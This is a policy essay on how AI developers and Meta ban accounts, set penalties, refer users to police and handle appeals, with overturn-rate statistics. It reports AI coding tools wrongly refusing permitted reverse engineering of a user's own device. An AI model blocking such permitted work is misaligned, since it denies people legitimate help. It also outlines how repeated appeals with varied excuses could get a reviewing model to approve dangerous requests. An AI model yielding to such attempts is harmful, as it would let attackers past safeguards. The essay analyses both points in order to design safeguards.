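The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on the case. Most came from users who said they didn't understand why Meta had banned them, or that the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Others said strangers had taken over their accounts and broken the rules. Some couldn't appeal or download their content, and some opened new accounts to pay for Meta's customer support but still got no useful help.

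These complaints don't show how often Meta bans the wrong person. People who know they broke a rule have little reason to write in, and the Board called many of the experiences anecdotal. The comments are more useful as a list of errors to look for. For example, if a stranger has taken over an account, a reviewer who looks only at the post will correctly find a violation but punish the wrong person. The reviewer would also need to check the login records for the evidence that would clear the owner.

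### Rules, reasons and shared warnings

Because the case was a pilot, the Oversight Board set out principles for the industry instead of formal recommendations, which Meta would have had to answer within 60 days. The principles cover appeals, public reporting and three subjects that bear directly on penalties.

Companies should explain which violations lead to graduated penalties and which can lead to an immediate ban, and publish how many strikes trigger each penalty. Knowing these thresholds, an abusive user could stop one strike short of a ban and wait for old strikes to expire. Immediate bans reduce that risk for the most dangerous behaviour. For lesser violations, a user who holds back to save an account is behaving much as the company wants.

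When a company penalises someone, it should name the rule and the penalty, and say whether software or a government request played a part. The Board wants users to have a dashboard where they can see and download their account status, past violations and appeals. Banned users should keep access to it, because they need the record most.

The Board also asked social media companies to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence, with dedicated channels for people at high risk. The companies already cooperate this way against terrorism and child abuse. This might have helped the journalist, because the man was active on several platforms.

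The risk would be greater if AI developers shared warnings about private chats. If one developer mistakes a crime novelist for a would-be killer and the others copy its decision, the novelist could lose access to every major chatbot at once. It would be safer for each developer to respond to a warning by reviewing its own records rather than banning the user automatically.

### The penalties AI developers publish

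OpenAI also has both routes to a ban. For some violations, it sends a warning and closes the account if the problem continues. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a "zero-tolerance policy" towards using the company's tools to help commit violence. Once OpenAI finds an offence that warrants a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones.

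OpenAI also has a penalty between a warning and a ban. Its guidance on account warnings and closures describes "temporary safety suspensions" over violence or child safety, which users can appeal through a link in the notice. This is close to what the Board found missing at Meta. The guidance doesn't specify how long a suspension lasts or how many warnings lead to a closure.

The reasons Anthropic lists for bans include repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation "on hold" because of unusual activity, and members can then ask for a review.

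| Penalty | Meta, on Instagram | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Usually after the first strike | Yes, by email | Yes |
| Partial restriction | No live broadcasts | No sharing of problematic chats | Slower or limited access |
| Temporary suspension | None for policy violations | For concerns about violence or child safety | Possible, and organisations can be put on hold |
| Ban without earlier strikes or warnings | For egregious violations | For helping to commit violence, among other offences | Possible, since it can end access on suspicion alone |

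Throttling, a penalty that slows an account down, makes mass-produced spam or automated scraping much less profitable, but it does almost nothing to stop someone who needs a single answer, such as where an ex-partner lives.

Anthropic warns businesses that use Claude through the API when violations across their entire account reach a threshold. A threshold based on the number of violations would penalise larger businesses. If one request in 10,000 breaks a rule, an app that sends a million requests a month would record 100 violations and one that sends 10,000 would record one, even though their users behave equally well. A threshold based on the share of requests that break a rule would treat the two apps alike, but a very large business could then have a lot of serious misuse without triggering a warning. Anthropic doesn't say in its guidance on warnings which kind it uses.

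### When a whole organisation loses access

Most public accounts of organisations losing access come from the people affected. Several have posted on OpenAI's developer forum, but these posts are unverified and give only one side. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a software developer in Kazakhstan wrote that OpenAI deactivated their organisation on 30 March 2026 without naming a violation. The developer said OpenAI rejected their appeal within 24 hours, again without naming a violation, and said it would not consider another.

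In *Account Deactivated in Error*, a UK developer guessed that they had lost access because of the countries some of their consumer apps' users came from, which they said they could not fully control. They offered to add geographic restrictions, and said they had also lost a $200 ChatGPT subscription bought in March. If the guess was right, a warning with a deadline might have solved the problem.

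According to *Account Deactivated*, OpenAI told another user in July 2026 that it was upholding a decision to issue a "warning", but the account was closed and the user had lost their chats, custom versions of ChatGPT and agents. *False Positive Account Deactivation* says that the closure stopped a production workflow, and that the notice had no appeal link, only a general reference to the help centre.

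OpenAI sometimes gives reasons for blocking an account. In a thread called *Open AI account blocked without clear reason*, a developer acknowledged that OpenAI's email had clearly stated the violation, but complained that appeals usually took about a week, which is a long time for a business whose product has stopped working.

Delays can also make a temporary penalty last longer than the company intended. *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban*, an April 2026 post on Google's developer forum, describes a user's suspension from Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The user had found and disconnected an outside program linked to the account. Google had promised to restore access within 72 hours of an appeal, but the account was still suspended after 90 hours.

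Some bans may be unrelated to how a person used the product. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported that some users said Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. If the documents were the reason, they were poor evidence for enforcing a rule about location, because a passport shows citizenship and many Russians live abroad. Calling such a ban a usage policy violation would also mislead the user and inflate any count of misuse.

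### Choosing a proportionate penalty

Under the Board's human rights test, a penalty is proportionate only if no milder one would work. Before penalising a business account, an AI company should therefore check whether it can stop the person responsible without stopping everyone else. If one customer of a property-management app uses its chatbot to track a neighbour, closing the app's account could cut off thousands of landlords and tenants who did nothing wrong. On OpenAI's forum, one contributor advised app developers to use safety identifiers, labels that let OpenAI tell an app's individual users apart. OpenAI can then act against one customer, provided the business supplies the identifiers and the customer doesn't sign up again.

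Closing the whole account is proportionate when the business itself is the problem, for example if it sells a service for unmasking anonymous critics. It may be necessary when a business ignores warnings or the danger is too urgent to wait. Otherwise, the developer could name the rule, describe the type of request that broke it and give the business a deadline to fix the problem.

A developer can also restrict the feature that a person misused. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to work out when a landlord's children leave school. The model should refuse, and a warning may be enough if the tenant stops. If the tenant keeps trying, the developer could switch off web search and agents for a month but still let the tenant use the account to write job applications. This follows the same logic as the Board's read-only mode. If the tenant describes a plan to attack the family, an immediate ban is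 justified.

A provider can ban a user from its model without taking away their files. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data or delete their account, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation. That exception makes sense, because someone banned for compiling a dossier shouldn't be able to download it. But the restriction should cover only the dossier, so that the user can still export harmless files such as thesis notes.

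Temporary suspensions are useful when the developer is unsure, because it can restore the account if a reviewer finds a mistake. But a company that runs its customer service on a model may lose customers within a day, so an emergency suspension of a business needs a reviewer on call.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

A ban protects other people only if the user needs the account to hurt them. Someone planning an attack may not need the account, so a developer also has to decide whether to tell the police.

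On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT the previous June. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's software flagged them, and about a dozen employees reviewed them. The company closed the account but did not contact the police.

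O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government, saying reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for a referral. Gizmodo had reported a similar test, under which reviewers could alert the police to someone they judged an imminent threat to others.

The failure was therefore different from the one in the Instagram case, where nobody at Meta reviewed the threats in time. OpenAI detected and escalated the chats, and people reviewed them. Those reviewers also had a responsibility that Meta's did not, because the chats in Canada had no audience and nobody else was likely to report them. In the Instagram case, Meta made no referral because the journalist could see the pictures of herself and had already gone to the police.

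The ban also failed to keep the shooter off OpenAI's service. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company learned of the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. A developer that bans a dangerous user and tells no one may lose track of them.

### OpenAI's lower threshold for calling the police

O'Leary told the government that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 if the new criteria had been in place. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact with the Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

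O'Leary said the work with experts took place "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer. The date matters because OpenAI could have applied the looser criteria to accounts it had already banned if it adopted them before the shooting. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later said OpenAI would recheck old cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that the company did not specifically confirm this. Meta made a comparable omission with the Colombian police cartoon, at first restoring only the posts of users who had appealed.

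Plaintiffs in some of the lawsuits over the shooting allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the case resembles cross-check, in which Meta let its business interests influence enforcement. Developers could guard against such influence by giving safety staff the final decision and recording any attempt to overrule them.

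British Columbia has also sued OpenAI. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting. That claim is hard to assess because the call would have come eight months before the attack, and the police might have had little to act on if the chats named no target or date. The province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give the government the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without that history, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's old threshold was too high or its staff misapplied it.

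In September, British Columbia's attorney general also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Van Dort argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. A law could set the same threshold for every developer and take the decision away from executives worried about their company's image. But if it punished only failures to report, developers would have a strong reason to report almost anyone who wrote about violence, including novelists and people who tell a chatbot about intrusive thoughts because they are afraid to tell anyone else.

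OpenAI now regularly refers users to law enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that the company disclosed the total on 30 October but did not say how many referrals led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the number compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. More than two referrals a day may be too many or too few, depending on how many of the users were dangerous, which the total does not show. OpenAI has promised a regular safety report from early 2027 but has not committed to including these details.

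In one case that OpenAI linked to, the company told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. The referral may have saved the boy's life. The farmer denies guilt through his lawyer, who also says OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Developers should hand over both sides of a conversation when they legally can, because the replies may show whether the user was asking for a plan, writing fiction or answering the model's own suggestions.

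## Appeals and what overturn rates measure

A user who loses an account by mistake can appeal to the company. The appeal may correct that decision, and the results of many appeals give outsiders some evidence of how often the company is wrong. The usual measure is the overturn rate, the share of appeals in which the company reverses its original decision. But this rate also depends on who appeals and how well the company reviews their cases.

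### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of bans, appeals and overturned bans. The earliest cover the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), and the latest cover the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages below are calculated from those totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturns as a share of appeals |
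|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. Appeals grew at about the same pace, but overturns grew 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain the change alongside the figures. There are several possible explanations:

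- Anthropic's bans became less accurate.
- Its reviewers became better at recognising wrong bans, or more willing to believe users.
- More of the people who appealed had good cases.
- One large mistake, such as a faulty classifier, led to many wrong bans that users then appealed.
- Anthropic decided many of the 2025 appeals in 2026.
- It started to count other kinds of ban.

The totals make it unlikely that delayed decisions explain more than a little of the rise. Even if Anthropic decided all 52,000 appeals from late 2025 in the following period, the combined overturn rate for the two groups of appeals would be 9.3%. Delays could also have made the 2025 rate look too low, but the true rate could already have been 10.6% only if Anthropic had decided fewer than a third of that period's appeals.

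A change in what counts as a ban doesn't fit the timing, because the wording changed before the overturn rate jumped. Anthropic mentioned only violations of the usage policy in its figures for early 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), but added violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions in its figures for late 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could still have banned many more people under those other rules in 2026, and some of those bans may have been easier to overturn. For example, a traveller might show that they don't live in an unsupported country.

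The totals can't distinguish careless bans from careful reviews of appeals, because both raise the overturn rate. Monthly figures for each rule would help, because a single faulty classifier would probably cause a sudden rise under one rule, while better reviewing would raise the rate under many.

### Why the overturn rate is not an error rate

Users appealed only about 3.5% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000. If the appealed bans were typical of the rest, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. If the overturned bans were the only wrong ones, the error rate was 0.4%. The published figures are consistent with both estimates, even though one is nearly 30 times the other.

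Appealed bans are probably not typical. Someone who runs a thousand fake accounts may not bother to appeal their bans, so unappealed bans could be more accurate than appealed ones. But wrongly banned people don't always appeal either. Someone with a free account may switch to another chatbot instead.

The number of wrong bans depends on two shares that Anthropic doesn't publish, namely the share of wrongly banned users who appeal (*a*) and the share of those appeals that succeed (*s*). If every overturn corrected a real mistake, then:

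wrong bans = overturned bans / (*a* × *s*)

If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded, there were 105,000 wrong bans, or about 1% of the total. If one in ten appealed and half of those appeals succeeded, there were 840,000, or about 7%.

Reviewers also uphold some wrong bans and overturn some justified ones, so neither 42,000 nor 1.2 million is a strict limit. Suppose that 29,500 of the appealed bans were wrong, and that reviewers overturned 80% of these but also 5% of the justified bans. They would then have overturned about 42,000 bans, including more than 18,000 that were justified. If instead they overturned only half of the wrong bans and none of the justified ones, about 21% of the appealed bans were wrong. If the same share of all bans were wrong, there would be 2.4 million wrong bans.

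The overturn rate also depends on which appeals are counted. Anthropic publishes how many appeals it received but not how many it decided, and its help page has warned that replies are slower than normal after a recent launch. If a quarter of the 398,000 appeals were undecided at the end of June, the overturn rate among decided appeals was 14%. Some appeals may also have been duplicates. In the second half of 2025, Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 42% of its users' appeals in the EU, rejected 48%, and classed the other 10% as duplicates. Without the duplicates, 47% of the appeals succeeded.

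Companies also reverse some mistakes before anyone appeals. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended an undisclosed number of accounts. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status log, records that the company investigated access problems for nearly two hours before announcing the cause. It restored accounts that day, later found more affected users, and closed the incident after almost 17 hours. OpenAI was right not to make everyone appeal, but an overturn rate based on appeals would leave out any account it restored without one.

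A company could estimate its error rate much better by rechecking a random sample of all its bans, including those that nobody appealed.

### What other AI developers publish

OpenAI doesn't include bans or appeals in the headline figures on its main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*. For the first half of 2026, those figures cover government requests for user data (including 146 for the content of users' accounts) and 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material.

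OpenAI also reports on its moderation in the EU, but those figures are difficult to compare with Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company classes warnings as suspensions of service and counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content. Treating every suspension as a lost account would therefore overestimate how many people OpenAI had shut out. The accompanying spreadsheets give complaint counts for the EU only.

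Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) has a similar limit. It covers only May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the DSA, so its figures can't be used to check the worldwide totals.

No AI Lockout's *Public Data*, an anonymous campaign page that collects such disclosures, also found no table from OpenAI like Anthropic's. Its entries for Google cover Search, general Google accounts and advertising, but not Google's AI products. It has no entries for Microsoft, Meta or xAI.

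### Complaints to platforms in the EU

Social media companies publish more because the DSA requires it. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles what very large platforms reported about users' complaints in the second half of 2025. Services that disclosed results decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed 39.1% of the original decisions, in full or in part. The table shows some of the largest services.

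| Service | Complaints | Share reversed, in full or in part |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram combined | 15.3 million | About 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Shein | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

The differences between services are a good reason not to read the reversal rate as "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate", as the article calls it. Read that way, Shein's rate would mean that it was wrong about almost every product removal that sellers disputed. Shein may instead have restored products that it had been right to remove, after sellers corrected their listings or sent missing documents. Its totals would look the same in either case.

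YouTube's low rate is also ambiguous. Its original decisions may have been more accurate, its reviewers may have been stricter, or it may have received more weak complaints. The DSA lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints, and YouTube imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million such suspensions. That suggests it received many weak complaints, although YouTube itself decided which ones were unfounded.

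The average reversal rate was lower over a longer period. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users had appealed since the law began to apply. Part of the difference may come from which services disclosed their results and how many complaints each received.

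Anthropic's overturn rate of 10.6% doesn't show that it makes fewer mistakes than TikTok. Most platform complaints probably concern posts or products, while Anthropic's figures cover only bans, many of which may involve fake accounts. An overturn rate is more useful for tracking one company over time, provided its rules and counting method stay the same. Even then, a sudden change is a reason to investigate but doesn't measure how many mistakes the company made.

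The platform figures show that companies change a great many decisions when users appeal. An AI developer that offered no appeals, or rejected them automatically, would probably leave many mistakes uncorrected.

### What makes an appeal work

Many people who commented on the Oversight Board's 2026 case about account bans said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Many also said the decisions appeared automatic, even on appeal. They objected to losing their accounts and to feeling that nobody had considered what they had to say.

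In its ruling on the case, the Oversight Board set out principles for fairer appeals. Users should be able to explain in writing why they think the company is wrong, which requires seeing the company's reasons and any exceptions that might apply. The Board also suggested letting users choose a tag for a possible exception, such as "it's satire". It said an appeal is not effective if the company runs the decision through the same automated process again. People should review borderline cases first, especially those that could lead to a ban for a single violation.

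A recent ban shows how much a user's explanation can matter. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known online as log4j for "cyber abuse", cutting off access to about $500 in credit. The researcher said they had only been reverse-engineering their own Samsung television, taking its software apart to see how it works. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

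Much of the code written to study a television could also help an attacker, so the deciding facts were who owned the device and what the researcher was doing with it. An appeal form with an option such as "I own this device" would direct a reviewer to those facts. The researcher had also published their work on the television two days before the ban and could have linked to it as evidence.

The ban had become a public controversy before OpenAI reversed it, and an OpenAI researcher had already said that blocks on reverse engineering were mostly accidental. It is unclear whether someone without a public following would have recovered the account as quickly. The journalist in the Board's case had a similar advantage because she had contacts at Meta.

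Users also need to know what evidence the company has. In November, *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, described unverified complaints from several people who had lost their ChatGPT accounts. One said OpenAI had told them that their account was linked to another it had already closed. The user denied having any other account, appealed, and was refused about an hour later. A reviewer could have examined the case properly in that time, but a user who doesn't know which other account they are supposed to own can do little more than deny owning it.

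A company has good reason to withhold some details, because people who run fake accounts could use them to avoid detection. It could still say that two accounts shared a payment card or a device. An innocent user could then explain, for example, that they had bought a second-hand laptop or shared a card with a relative.

The reviewer also needs the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent dispute bodies, reports that platforms often fail to send it the content it needs to judge a case (*Transparency Report*, 2026). An internal reviewer has the same problem if the company shows them only a classifier's label and not the conversation.

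The law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's appeal systems for Facebook and Instagram do not appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence.

### The cost of a fuller review

Reading a user's explanation takes time. Facebook and Instagram received about 15.3 million complaints in the EU in six months. Spending one more minute on each would take 255,000 hours, or the work of about 300 full-time reviewers. The extra reading would also delay decisions unless Meta hired more people, and a late decision is of little use to someone who posted about a protest the day after it happened.

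This objection is weaker for bans, because there are fewer of them and a wrong one does more harm. If Anthropic had spent ten minutes on each of its 398,000 appeals in early 2026, it would have needed about 80 full-time reviewers. Software could reduce the work by sorting out obvious spam accounts and sending the doubtful cases to people.

Tags could save some of this time by showing a reviewer which exception to consider. The company could also count the tags on successful appeals. If many appeals under one rule were tagged "news reporting", it would know that its reviewers or classifiers were missing that exception. Dishonest users would choose whichever tag seemed most likely to work, so reviewers should use a tag to see what to check and never decide an appeal on the tag alone.

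A language model could read users' explanations much faster than people can, and the Oversight Board accepts that AI could make reviews more accurate and thorough. But the review has to differ usefully from the original decision. Running the same classifier on the same conversation again would mostly repeat its mistakes. A stronger model that also reads the full rule and the user's explanation might notice something the classifier missed.

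A second human doesn't guarantee a different review either, as the Öcalan case showed. OpenAI said in its EU report for 2024 that human agents typically reviewed violations that could lead to account termination, and that a human agent also reviewed appeals. If both agents see the same material and follow the same instructions, the appeal can catch a careless mistake but not one caused by the instructions themselves.

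OpenAI's current public description of its appeals is less specific. OpenAI says it "may reassess" a decision using any additional information the user provides, but doesn't say whether a person will do this. It also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process. This warning could help reviewers keep up with genuine appeals, but it may discourage innocent users who aren't sure how to prove their case. OpenAI could reduce that risk by making clear that it won't penalise anyone for losing an honest appeal.

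The reviewer of an appeal against a ban should consider the penalty as well as the violation. A user may have broken a rule without deserving to lose the account permanently. If the appeal form covers only whether the violation occurred, the reviewer has no reason to consider a warning or a short suspension instead.

### When a final decision is wrong

Companies need to close cases eventually, or a few persistent users could take up much of the reviewers' time. Closing a case becomes a problem when new information shows that the decision was wrong.

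After OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June, Madbaron (2026) complained on the company's developer forum, in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, that appealing early had left them worse off than people who waited. OpenAI had restored those people's accounts, they wrote, but kept theirs closed because it had already rejected their appeal. A support representative later replied that OpenAI had banned the account a day before the mass suspensions and that a specialist team had reviewed it manually. If so, this ban had a different cause, and outsiders can't tell whether it was justified.

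The representative said that support staff could not reverse a final decision or start a second review, which is worrying even if OpenAI was right about this user. In an email that Madbaron quoted, support had acknowledged the frustration of users whose appeals it had reviewed "before a broader fix was in place". If a company discovers that its software was at fault, it should also reopen cases it rejected on appeal, such as the five over the Colombian police cartoon.

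A company could limit appeals without ruling out such corrections. For example, it could allow one appeal for each ban, and another if the user has new evidence or the company has changed the rule or classifier. Google allows up to two appeals for some disabled accounts, according to No AI Lockout, although these are general Google accounts.

### Appealing against a refusal

Anthropic's help page on appeals covers bans, warnings and organisations on hold, but gives no procedure for appealing a refusal or a real-time block. In its EU report, Anthropic describes the training and prompt classifiers that prevent harmful answers as "safety-by-design", separately from the content moderation it reports under the DSA.

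Treating bans and blocked requests differently makes some sense. An appeal against a ban can restore an account or clear a user's record, but someone whose request is blocked usually just wants an immediate answer. If a student asks a chemistry question the night before an exam, a successful appeal a week later would not help.

A useful appeal would have to take only seconds. The user could click a button to say that the block was a mistake and explain what they were trying to do. A stronger model would then read the explanation, the conversation and the full rule, and could allow the answer. This would help people whose harmless requests contained words that a simple filter associated with danger.

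Letting users appeal to a reviewing model would also give attackers another way to get a dangerous answer. Suppose the model wrongly approved 2% of dangerous requests. Someone who could appeal 50 times, with a different excuse each time, would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once if the errors were independent. A developer would have to limit the number of appeals and exclude the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons. It could be more generous with requests where a mistaken approval would do little harm.

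For now, most users rephrase a blocked request. This is quick and works well when the original wording was unclear. But it favors users who are fluent in the languages the model handles best, and the developer may never learn that the block was wrong. Success can also depend on luck, as the Oversight Board's repeated requests for political flyers showed.

Feedback buttons help the developer find a bad filter, but the user who clicks one still doesn't get an answer. They work best for correcting a rule that affects many people. The ban on log4j was part of a wider dispute over reverse engineering, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (Puri, 2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools had reportedly restricted such work, and OpenAI called its blocks accidental. Unblocking one user would not have helped the others, so OpenAI needed to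 correct the rule for everyone. A developer could make such corrections easier by grouping complaints by rule, testing a sample of the disputed requests and publishing what it changed.

For people who need the same kind of help every week, verification is the best substitute. A penetration tester can prove their credentials once instead of defending each request. Verification is less suitable for someone who wants to examine their own television once, and it doesn't prevent every kind of ban. One person in 凤凰网科技's report said they lost their account despite belonging to an OpenAI access programme for cybersecurity and using a physical security key. They suspected the cause was connecting through servers in different regions, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

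Even a good appeal procedure wouldn't help with some refusals. If a tenant says they need their landlord's home address to deliver legal papers, a reviewer usually can't tell whether that is true. The model can still explain how to serve the papers through a court.

### People who have nothing to appeal

The landlord is not a user in this conversation. On social media, a doxing victim can report the post and appeal if the platform leaves it up. Automattic, for instance, has a separate category for appeals by people who reported something. If a chatbot gives the tenant the landlord's address, the landlord has no post to report or decision to appeal.

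OpenAI accepts reports from outsiders and says it will tell them, "as appropriate", whether it took action. It can also block particular search results in ChatGPT, so if ChatGPT's search links to a web page that lists the landlord's address, the landlord can ask OpenAI to block that page. But if the model combines a property record, a child's school newsletter and a gym's photographs into a description of the family's week, each result may look harmless on its own.

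Outsiders may also find it hard to use the reporting systems that exist. In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, tested ChatGPT's reporting system and concluded that it fell short of basic expectations (Brandstätter, 2025, *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*). The group's warning was about child users, who can at least see the answers they want to report, while the landlord can't.

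A developer could let people request that its models not compile information about them, without requiring proof that anyone had tried. This would help someone who is hiding from a stalker. The developer would have to check who was asking, protect what would amount to a list of vulnerable people, and avoid blocking requests about other people with the same names. It would also have to refuse some requests, such as one from a minister trying to stop reporters from tracing the minister's property, and the minister could then appeal the refusal.

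## Review by outside bodies

If an internal appeal fails, Meta's users can take the case to the Oversight Board, and social media users in the EU can take it to an out-of-court dispute body. The Board studies a few cases closely and uses them to advise Meta on its rules. Dispute bodies decide thousands of cases, but their decisions don't bind the platforms.

### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

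The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). That is one decision for roughly every 8,600 appeals. A standard case can take half a year. A third of the appeals came from the United States and Canada and only 3% from sub-Saharan Africa. *Algorithms, appeals, and avenues*, an academic study of the Board's cases, notes that few of them concern Africa.

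The annual report doesn't give the share of rulings that went against Meta, but at least 31 of the 65 (48%) did. Those 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues only when Meta has already reversed its original decision. The share could be much higher, depending on the other 34.

Meta put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust in 2019 and later promised another $150 million, as the Board announced at the time. By April 2026 the Board had received more than $280 million and published more than 200 decisions, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. That is up to $1.4 million per decision, which overstates the cost of a ruling because the money also pays for policy advice and some of it was for future years. Even so, nobody could afford to review ordinary account bans this way.

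### What the 75% figure counts

The Board's best reply to the complaint that it hears too few cases is that its recommendations affect everyone who uses Meta's platforms. In its five-year review, the Board says Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. A nearly identical figure in the annual report, 74%, covers recommendations that Meta has implemented, is working on or says it already follows. The table shows the Board's count in August 2025.

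| Status, as judged by the Board | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows Meta did it | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows Meta did part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it did it or already does it, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

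The top four rows add up to 77%, not 74%, and the table covers 315 recommendations although the Board had made 317. The Board doesn't explain either difference. More importantly, published evidence confirmed full or partial implementation of only about a third of the recommendations. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), Board members Yoshino and Lemos make the more careful claim that Meta had adopted roughly 75% in whole or in part, but even their wording seems to include work that Meta had not finished.

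Meta doesn't publish a comparable percentage. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports only that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. In an appendix, Meta gives updates on 89 recommendations for the second half of that year. It rated 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term, and planned no further updates on the other two. These counts leave out recommendations Meta closed earlier, so they can't confirm or refute the Board's figure.

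The appendix shows that Meta can call a recommendation complete without meeting the Board's test for it. In 2024 Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to study posts, with its Content Library. The Board's test was a survey in which at least 75% of a representative sample of users said they could reasonably continue their research with the new tool. Meta marked the recommendation complete after describing improvements and continuing conversations with users, but it reported no survey. It also marked a request for figures on account restrictions by region and country as complete, although it cited reports that cover only the EU.

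### Evidence that the Board changes anything

The Board's opinion on home addresses led to one of its most far-reaching changes. Since early 2025, Facebook and Instagram users who break certain rules for the first time can avoid a strike by completing a short lesson about the rule. In three months, nearly 3 million people started the lesson and more than 80% finished it. Well over 2 million people therefore avoided a strike, far more than a ruling on a single post could help. The figures don't show whether those people broke fewer rules afterwards.

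Meta let users add an explanation when they appealed against hate speech removals, and later extended the option to all its Community Standards. According to the Oversight Board, users made more than 7 million hate speech appeals in February 2024, and 80% of those users added an explanation. This seems to conflict with the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's appeals don't appear to let users add explanations, though some types of appeal may have lacked the option.

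After Meta relaxed its rule on the word "shaheed", the Board's data team found a 19.5% rise in daily posts that used the word and had more than 50,000 views. The team compared the periods before and after the change, so some of the rise could reflect events in the news. Nearly all the evidence of the Board's influence comes from the Board or Meta, and there is no known independent study of whether Meta makes fewer mistakes because of the Board.

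### When Meta doesn't ask

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Board, told Fortune (2025) that the change to the hate speech rules "came as a surprise to us". The Board could not stop the changes, but it criticised them three months later, saying Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" (BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*).

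Some critics thought the Board was shielding Meta from criticism. A coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others called on its members to resign, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. Resigning would have drawn attention to the Board's weakness, but would also have ended the only binding outside review that most of Meta's users have.

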